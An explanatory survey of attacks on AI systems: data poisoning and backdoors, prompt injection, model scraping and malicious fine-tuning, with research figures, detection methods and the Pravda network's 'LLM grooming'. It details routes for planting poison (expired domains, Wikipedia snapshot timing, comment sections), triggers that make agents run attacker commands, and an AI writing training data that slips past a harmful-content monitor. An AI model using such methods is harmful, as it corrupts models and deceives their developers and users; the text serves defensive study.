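# Who attacks AI systems: model poisoners, prompt injectors, data scrapers and malicious fine-tuners

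## What are the four roles, and which part of an AI system does each attack?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave, extract information from it, or use it in a way its developer forbids. The field that studies such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ties the field to the fact that these systems learn statistically from data. An AI model learns its behaviour from examples, many of them made by strangers, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. The model also takes in strangers' text once people start to use it.

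Four roles come up repeatedly in this literature. The model poisoner plants material in the data that someone else's model will learn from. The prompt injector hides instructions in a document, web page or email that a model will process for another person. The data scraper queries a model in bulk and keeps the answers. The malicious fine-tuner trains an existing model further so that it helps with things it used to refuse. Each role reaches a different part of the system, and how developers build and release a model determines which parts each attacker can reach.

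### From web pages to a working agent

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers run examples through layers of connected nodes, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. Those strengths are the weights. No engineer chooses them one by one, and researchers still poorly understand how they produce a given answer. A harmful change to the weights is therefore much harder to spot than a bad line of code.

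The first stage of building a model is collecting training examples. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text to make the best use of its computing power. Developers get this much text by copying it from a wide range of public sources. Anyone who can publish a web page or contribute to a public dataset can therefore reach this stage without access to the developer's computers. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) points out that most smaller organisations cannot afford to collect and label enough data themselves. They rely on public or commercial datasets, which exposes them to tampering by suppliers and insiders.

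In pretraining, the developer feeds this data to the model. A language model learns to predict the next token at this stage. Only the developer's staff and whoever runs the hardware have direct access. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is one reason an attacker who wants a model usually starts from somebody else's.

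Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers typically show the model ideal answers, then have people compare several of its answers and reward it for the kind they prefer. Much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from fine-tuning, which is part of the model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with them. Everyone who writes or rates an example answer has a small influence on the weights, and a developer may recruit many such people. Business customers often fine-tune a finished model again for their own purposes.

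How a developer releases a model determines who can get its weights. The developer can keep them on its own servers and offer an API, the interface through which other people's programs send requests to the model. It can then log or limit customers' questions and ban customers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted copy through the API. A developer can instead release an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where nobody is monitoring.

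Once people start using the model, the text it reads while answering is called its context. The context includes the user's question, standing instructions from whoever built the application, documents the application has looked up, results from tools, and notes from earlier sessions. An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or an email account. Software around the model repeatedly carries out the action the model selects, adds the result to the context, and prompts the model for the next step.

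Vassilev and colleagues explain that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. A sentence from a retrieved web page sits in the context beside the user's request, and nothing reliably marks it as information rather than an instruction. So anyone who can email the user or edit a page the agent visits can also get text into the model's context.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides the process more finely, into eight stages, including separate ones for packaging model files, retrieval and memory, and tool use. This division helps engineers decide where to put a defence, but knowing what each attacker controls is enough to tell the attackers apart.

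### What each attacker controls

A data poisoner places material in someone else's training data so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wants. The poisoner controls only that material, and the developer runs the training without knowing it is there. The effect is stored in the model's weights, which all its users share. Some poisoners want a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the attacker needs to know what text the developer is likely to collect, but not how the model works internally.

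The prompt injector controls part of the model's context but doesn't change its weights. In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the model reads on behalf of someone else, usually the victim. A jailbreaker, by contrast, is a user who tries to get the model to abandon its own safeguards. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* classes prompt injection as transient and data poisoning as persistent. This is right about the weights, since clearing the context returns the model to its earlier state. It fits less well when an agent keeps a memory, because an injected instruction can be stored there and return in later sessions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include this route in their survey.

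The word "poisoning" can blur the distinction between model poisoners and prompt injectors. Researchers also speak of poisoning the collection of documents that a company's chatbot searches before it answers. This doesn't change the model's weights, and Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection, so it belongs to the injector. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the word alone insufficient, since the target may be pretraining data, a document store, a tool's description or even the tests that people use to evaluate a model. An attacker can use the same web page to poison a model, if a developer copies the page into a training set, and to inject a prompt, if an assistant opens it to answer a question.

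The scraper only queries a model and records its outputs. (AI developers also "scrape" the web for training data, but the scraper here collects from the model.) Some scrapers copy the model's skill through adversarial distillation, which means using its outputs without authorisation to train another model. Others extract information, such as passages the model has memorised from its training data or confidential text in its context. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by the direction of flow between data and models, and puts copying a model and recovering its training data in separate classes. Here they belong to the same attacker role, because both need the same access and look much the same to the developer.

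A scraper's query can look exactly like a paying customer's. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) observe that developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They distinguish this practice from an attack by its intent and legitimacy. Many providers prohibit distillation in their terms of service, so whether someone counts as a scraper depends partly on what those terms allow.

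The malicious fine-tuner deliberately trains a model to remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities. This attacker either downloads an open-weight model or uploads examples to a fine-tuning API, where the provider's machines run the training. Wang and Luan class harmful fine-tuning with poisoning, as data acting on a model, and the two do overlap, since bad examples shift the weights in both. But a poisoner depends on an unwitting developer to do the training, while a fine-tuner with downloaded weights can train and use the altered model without anyone else's help.

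One case resembles both malicious fine-tuning and poisoning. An attacker may train a backdoor into a free model and post it for strangers to download. The attacker runs the training, as a malicious fine-tuner does, but the victim is an unsuspecting user, as in poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and treat it as an attack on the supply chain.

### One actor, several roles

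A role is something that an attacker does to an AI system. A threat actor is the person or organisation behind the attack, such as a state, a criminal group, a competitor, an activist or an insider. One actor can take on all four roles. An intelligence service, for example, could publish thousands of articles in the hope that developers will train on them, and hide instructions in documents that foreign officials will give to their AI assistants. It could also query a foreign company's best model through many accounts to help train a domestic one, and retrain an open-weight model to write the malicious code that hosted models refuse to write. A commercial rival might only scrape, and a hobbyist with rented hardware might only fine-tune.

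Hashemi Natanzi and Tang likewise say that their seven attacker types are not mutually exclusive. In their example, an attacker begins as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for a system to retrieve it, and exploits the agent's behaviour to gain further access. Finding planted text in a dataset therefore shows which role someone played, but not who they are.

### Where the NIST taxonomy places them

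The NIST taxonomy (AI 100-2 E2025) is meant to give researchers and security staff a common vocabulary, and NIST says it plans to update the taxonomy every year. Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive AI, such as a spam filter that sorts messages into classes, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They then sort attacks by stage, objective, capability and knowledge.

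Stage is mainly a division between attacks during training and attacks on a deployed model. The objectives are four:

- **Availability:** the attacker stops other people from getting timely, usable service.
- **Integrity:** the attacker makes the system perform badly at its intended job and produce what the attacker wants.
- **Privacy:** the attacker obtains restricted information. This covers personal data, and also the developer's secrets, such as the weights or the design of the model.
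- **Misuse:** the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. This objective appears only for generative AI.

Capability means what the attacker can control. The taxonomy has four capabilities for generative AI, and they match the roles closely. The poisoner has training data control. The injector has resource control, meaning control of the documents, pages or other material that a model takes in while running. The scraper has query access, and the malicious fine-tuner has model control, which includes using a public fine-tuning API. The match is imperfect because jailbreakers also work through query access, and a person who posts a backdoored model also has model control.

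Attackers' objectives match the roles much less well. The taxonomy's index reasonably lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, since an injector can make an assistant useless, have it give a false summary, or have it forward private emails. The index lists data poisoning under availability and integrity, and backdoors under integrity and privacy. Only the other two roles each have one obvious objective, which is privacy for the scraper and misuse for the malicious fine-tuner.

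An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from everything, including the weights, in a white-box attack to little more than inputs and outputs in a black-box attack, with gray-box attacks in between. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has all the weights. Scrapers normally have only black-box access, and poisoners and injectors often need no more. These categories aren't strict, because an attacker can develop a method on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one, and Vassilev and colleagues report that some such methods carry over.

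Of the four roles, the malicious fine-tuner fits the division by stage least well, because fine-tuning is training that happens after release. The taxonomy calls the attack "fine-tuning circumvention" and includes it in the diagram and glossary, but not in the numbered index.

### The map of eleven attacks

Kiribuchi and colleagues find the NIST scheme repetitive, with some justification. The same attack can appear under several objectives, and model poisoning alone has three identification numbers. They instead sort attacks by technique into eleven types, lettered A to K, and mark on a diagram of an AI system where each one strikes.

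The four roles cover five of the eleven attacks. The model poisoner uses data poisoning (D), the prompt injector uses prompt injection (H), the data scraper uses model extraction (A) and gathers information about training data (B), and the malicious fine-tuner uses adversarial fine-tuning (J). Two more attacks are closely related to these. Model poisoning (C) here means tampering directly with the model or the training program, and prompt stealing (G) means using an AI-generated image to work out the text that produced it. The other four fall outside the roles: inputs that trick a model into a wrong prediction (E), inputs that run up its computing costs (F), malicious code inside a model file (I), and an attack on memory chips called Rowhammer (K).

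NIST's taxonomy describes adversarial fine-tuning in its body but does not give it an index number. Kiribuchi and colleagues, whose comparison follows the index numbers, present it as an attack that NIST does not cover. They also did not find it in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks for security professionals. Their own entry links fine-tuning to leaks of training data as well as to the loss of safeguards, so a person who retrains a model may be after the same memorised text as a scraper.

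They also count jailbreaks as prompt injection, reasoning that "jailbreak" refers to a result and "prompt injection" to a technique. This grouping is sensible for an engineer building a filter, but it is a poor choice for anyone asking who the attackers are, because it puts a user who attacks a system in the same category as a stranger who attacks the user.

The table below sorts the roles by what the attacker can reach and what the attacker gets.

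| Role | Stage | Access needed | Thing changed or taken | Typical gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoner | Data collection, before someone else's pretraining or fine-tuning | A way to get material into data that the developer will use | Changes the weights, for every user of the model | Answers that suit the attacker, or a backdoor to trigger later |
| Prompt injector | Use, especially by agents | A way to write to a page, file, email or tool result that enters the context | Changes the context and leaves the weights alone | Private data, or an action under the user's authority |
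| Data scraper | Use, through an API or application | Permission to send queries, often a great many | Takes answers and changes nothing | Training material for a rival model, or memorised and confidential text |
| Malicious fine-tuner | After release | Downloaded weights or a fine-tuning API | Changes the weights of the attacker's own copy | A model that complies with harmful requests |

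## How does poisoned training data change a model, and how much is needed?

A data poisoner relies on the developer's ordinary training process to teach the model whatever the planted text contains. For each batch of text, the training program computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that come next. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, whether or not the batch contains poisoned pages.

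### How a trigger forms

Suppose a few hundred documents in the training data contain an odd phrase followed by text the attacker chose. At first the model rates that text as very unlikely, so the loss is high and the training program adjusts the weights to make it more likely. Millions of clean documents limit this shift, because a model that produced the attacker's text everywhere would predict them badly. But a model that produces it only after the odd phrase has a low loss on both kinds of document. Over many batches, training moves the weights towards this behaviour, and the phrase becomes a trigger for the attacker's text.

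The attacker's aim is a sum of two losses. Let x be an ordinary input, y the correct output for it, t the trigger, and y* the output that the attacker wants. The attacker hopes for weights that make this total small:

average loss on (x, y) + average loss on (x with t added, y*)

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean inputs, so the developer finds nothing wrong when testing it. The second makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger is present. The attacker supplies examples only for the second term, and the developer supplies the rest and pays for the training.

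*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined what poisoned training leaves inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. In its experiments, a fixed trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into components called features. Some features detected the trigger, others carried the signal through the model, and others tracked the new language. Switching off certain features suppressed the change of language, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control that change.

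### Backdoors, degradation and planted beliefs

A backdoor is hidden because it affects the model's behavior only when a trigger is present. In broad degradation, the poisoner wants the model to work badly for everyone, so there is no trigger. Developers are more likely to notice this because routine tests measure general ability.

A planted belief lies somewhere between the two. The model stays competent but favours a certain claim, company or political position whenever the subject comes up. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to prefer one of two rival firms, such as Boeing over Airbus. An investigator examining such a model has no odd phrase to look for, and any single biased answer could pass for an ordinary mistake.

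The mix of clean and poisoned data can affect which of these outcomes occurs. *SilentCall* (2026), which studied backdoors in agents, found that when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the hidden behaviour no longer depended on its trigger. This fits the sum above, since the first term has little influence when there are too few clean examples. Training on a narrow task can also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Earlier researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) reproduced this under a range of other conditions in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

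### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, summarises an experiment in which the poison was 0.1% of the pretraining data. Percentages make large models look safer, because these models train on more text and an attacker would have to write more to reach the same percentage.

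Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each standard run used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, so the largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

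The researchers planted a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. According to Anthropic, they could measure this directly on a freshly pretrained model, whereas a behaviour such as writing vulnerable code shows up reliably only after fine-tuning. They compared the perplexity of the models' output, roughly how unpredictable the text is from one token to the next, on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

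The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of that data, about one token in 620,000. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens, and the same documents made up 0.0035% of its data. The attack worked on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest.

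If poison had to make up a fixed share of the training data, an attacker's work would grow with the dataset. At 0.1%, the 13-billion-weight model would take 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length, and a model trained on 11 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 million documents. If the number of documents needed is nearly constant, the attacker's work stays the same while developers collect from more pages, any of which might carry the poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the extra clean text. The clean text probably also does little to undo the association, because the trigger hardly ever appears in it.

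The pattern held in several other settings. The team taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API gave the same result.

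Souly and colleagues did not show a working attack on a finished product. They tested no model with more than 13 billion weights and did not put the poisoned models through realistic safety training. Anthropic adds that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safeguards or corrupt code than ones that produce gibberish. The team also put the documents into the training set themselves. Anthropic considers getting material included the attacker's main difficulty, since anyone sure of placing one page could make that page longer. The figure of 250 therefore refers to documents that reach training, and an attacker may have to publish many more.

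### When clean data strengthens the poison

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, extra clean data did little to dilute the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data makes an otherwise weak poison work.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion weights. They told the model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Training on the original 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced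 no German, so longer training was not the cause.

This experiment depends on subliminal learning, a known effect in which one model passes a trait to a copy of itself through data that seems unrelated to the trait. But Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern without it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples of obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, again tied to the name Michael. Trained on these alone, the model answered general questions from Michael in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 examples of current bird names under other users' names, the rate rose to 71.9%. In a small image classifier, adding correctly labelled digits raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

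The experiment closest to a safety problem had a smaller effect. The poison paired an instruction to cheat on a stated test with answers that did so. When given this instruction, a model trained only on the poison gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time. The rate was 15.7% when 80% of the training examples were clean. These are the highest rates each run reached during training, so they may somewhat overstate the effect.

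The proposed explanation is about credit. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always appear together, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. Training tends to credit the task, because it is the larger feature and needs a smaller change to the weights. In a normal chat there are no number lists, so nothing happens. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, and the credit moves to the name. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model, in which L is the share of the trait that appears in a chat containing the trigger:

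L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger, respectively. The researchers chose the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to about 0.76. Unrelated clean data has q = 0 and leaves L at 0.03.

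The formula also implies that a minimum amount of poison is necessary, and the German experiment needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. The formula doesn't explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean data. Clarke and colleagues call it a simplified hypothesis.

These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues. In the Llama fine-tuning experiment, every dataset already contained as many refusals of harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned examples. The model was therefore trained on harmful requests both with and without the trigger from the start, which may be why further clean data changed so little.

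Clean data can also weaken a backdoor if it contains the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) kept the prompt that elicited an unwanted trait but replaced some of the answers under it with clean ones, which weakened the trait in every setup. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily do this and will mostly add clean examples without it, the kind that sharpened the backdoor in *Homeopathic Learning*.

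Clarke and colleagues worked almost entirely with small models, light fine-tuning and poison they had built themselves, and they did not test pretraining. Even so, the finding undermines one natural kind of audit. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a suspicious batch of data, sees no change and approves the batch could still get a backdoor after training on that batch mixed with the rest of the data.

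### Getting poison into a training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways an outsider could get malicious data into a large dataset. The first exploited the fact that many image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, so each user downloaded the images again. Some of the domains had expired, and anyone could buy them and serve different images. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large sets of captioned images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. The second method exploited the predictable schedule on which Wikipedia makes downloadable copies of its pages. A malicious edit made just before a page is copied stays in the copy, even if a moderator removes the edit from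 the live page minutes later.

Those prices are out of date. Carlini and colleagues warned the datasets' maintainers, and six of the ten adopted integrity checks. The maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each file, and the download program rejects any file that doesn't match. This blocks the expired-domain attack, but it also rejects images that a website has merely resized or re-encoded, and it can't detect poison that was already on the page when the maintainer computed the hash.

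Developers of language models draw mostly on general crawls of the web, where there is often no earlier trusted version to compare with. Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections, which offer a way to get text into these crawls without buying anything. They estimated that a comment on a randomly chosen page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set, the product of three probabilities. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the test comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

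At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Automated posting could reach that number, but the comparison with Souly and colleagues understates the difficulty. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues also simulated the comments on stored pages rather than posting them on real websites, where spam protection might have stopped some. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed completely because the crawler's plain text omits them.

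The type of poison matters too. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. The gibberish poison that Souly and colleagues tested is the easiest kind to measure, but it may also be among the easiest to remove.

### Does the poison survive later training?

After fine-tuning a model on ideal answers and people's preferences, developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Pretraining poison would matter much less if these stages removed backdoors, but results so far are mixed on whether they do.

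The TrojAI report summarises an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data planted four behaviours. Three persisted measurably through fine-tuning and preference training: producing gibberish, favouring a false belief and revealing the prompt. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not persist as strongly.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, using a backdoor meant to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. In the most successful version, the trigger was a kind of text that could appear naturally in a user's request. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-weight agent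 issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability, and they almost never issued the command without the trigger.

Hu and colleagues got the 92.7% by running each prompt 32 times and counting a success if the command appeared even once. This is reasonable for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but it is very different from succeeding on 92.7% of single attempts. They also used a large amount of poison, around 500,000 documents. When they cut it to 2,500 documents, in a single run with a rarer trigger that an attacker would have to plant, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, down from 20.0% for the same trigger at the full amount. A few hundred documents are enough to make a freshly pretrained model produce gibberish, but nobody has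 shown that they are enough to make a finished agent take a harmful action.

Planted beliefs faded much more. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, poison making up 0.1% of tokens raised a 1.3-billion-weight model's preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points, of which 2.6 remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models kept a smaller share of the effect, whereas the backdoor of Hu and colleagues grew stronger in larger models.

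Clean preference training can also deactivate a backdoor, as it did in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). Researchers had planted the backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning about 90 examples, 2% of those that teach the model to refuse, and it had worked on over 90% of triggered prompts. Hu and colleagues drew their preference data from the same source, a collection of human judgements released by Anthropic, but training on it barely affected their backdoor.

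A likely reason is that the preference data teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. This directly opposes a backdoor that makes the model comply, but has no bearing on whether an agent should run a certain command. The TrojAI summary fits this explanation, since the backdoor that persisted least there was also the one against refusals. However, none of these experiments was designed to test this explanation, and they differ in many other ways.

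### Filters, scanners and other defences

Filtering the data is the most obvious defence, but when a small number of documents is enough to poison a model, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues also found that their most effective poison read like ordinary technical prose, which left little for a filter to match. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested rejected about 94% of pages with planted comments, but they also rejected 93% of pages with natural comments. They were removing low-quality pages, and the poison made no significant difference to the rejection rate. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that an AI model with enough attempts could write training data that passed a monitor for harmful material and still made a small research model misaligned.

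Provenance checks look at where text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and compare copies of a page from different dates to spot new material. These proposals are sensible, but the researchers did not measure how much poison they would stop or how much good text developers would lose.

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't see its training data, so it has to examine the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for three signs:

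- The model pays attention to a trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.
- With suitable prompting, the model reproduces fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger.
- Partial or garbled versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. The largest model tested had 14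 billion weights. The scanner also needs access to the weights, so a customer with only API access can't use it.

False alarms are a bigger problem for Neural Sentinel, a scanner introduced in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). It correctly labelled four of five backdoored models, but rated the fifth "suspicious" along with all 17 clean models. An investigator can use such a tool to decide which models to examine first, but not to clear any of them for use.

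Some methods find only phrases close in meaning to a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that put such phrases at the top of its list when tested on a well-known backdoored model, but none of them set off the backdoor. An analyst would have a strong hint about what to look for, but no proof that the model had a backdoor.

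Test results also depend on how much the defender knows in advance. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models so that researchers can compare methods under realistic conditions. In these conditions, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model for comparison, and can't be sure that there is a backdoor.

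Detecting a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which a simple classifier used a model's internal activity to predict that the model was about to misbehave. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random bad case above a random normal one, was above 99%. However, the researchers had built the backdoors themselves, so the classifier may not work as well on an attacker's.

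Attempts to remove backdoors have partly succeeded. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. More specialised training can work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a method that disturbs a model's internal activity during training and makes backdoors easier to remove, even when the defender doesn't know the trigger.

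Hu and colleagues recommend checking each action an agent tries to take before it happens. Whatever the trigger was, the agent still has to issue the malicious command, so a filter can block it, a person can refuse to approve it, or a restricted environment can limit the damage. They did not measure how well these safeguards would have stopped their own attack. The safeguards also offer little protection against a planted belief, because the harm is in the answer itself.

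## Who tries to poison models, and what have they gained?

Governments, artists, website owners, marketers and AI companies' own staff can all have reasons to tamper with what models learn. To show that a suspect has poisoned a model, an investigator needs evidence that the suspect meant to influence it, that the suspect's material reached its training data, and that the model behaves differently as a result. Investigators can find evidence of intent fairly easily, but they rarely find evidence that the material changed the model's behavior.

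### The Pravda network

The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It started in April 2022. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

The sites have very few readers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. Yet the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. The nonprofit concluded that the articles were probably meant for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). The network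 has since grown. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, counted nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles in 2025.

This evidence of intent is indirect. The most explicit statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a roundtable there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network spreads Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard does not show that he runs it. Propagandists also have a reason to exaggerate their influence, since a campaign that seems powerful is easier to fund.

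### What chatbots repeat

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The testers asked each chatbot about each claim three times, first as a curious user might, then with a question that assumed the claim was true, and finally as a propagandist who wanted new material. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest did neither.

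That doesn't mean the network caused a third of the answers to be wrong. Only 56 answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites, and some of those debunked the claim. At least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim therefore had no such link, although two of the chatbots never show their sources. NewsGuard also counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it added a warning to be cautious.

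Academic researchers replied in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts. They tested 13 prompts on four chatbots in Manchester and Bern, using four instances of each chatbot in each city. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations followed prompts about obscure details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources are scarce. They argue that if grooming worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

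This argument doesn't rule out grooming. A propagandist can deliberately write about subjects that nobody else covers, or create a void by inventing an event, and the researchers accept that some voids may be artificial. Their results are better evidence that the network's influence is narrow than that nobody is attempting grooming.

Three later tests produced very different figures. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. In the largest test, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro automated both the writing of questions and the scoring of answers.

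| Test | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims from the Pravda network, each asked in three ways | 450 from ten chatbots | 33.55% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 prompts on Kremlin claims, from widely debunked to obscure | 416 from four chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR | 30 questions on 15 false claims from Russia, China or Iran | 180 from six chatbots | About three-quarters debunked the claim |
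| GDI | Contested or false claims that mainstream news had not covered | 128 from each of two models | About 70% repeated the claim, some with a caveat |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and from news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 from five models | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

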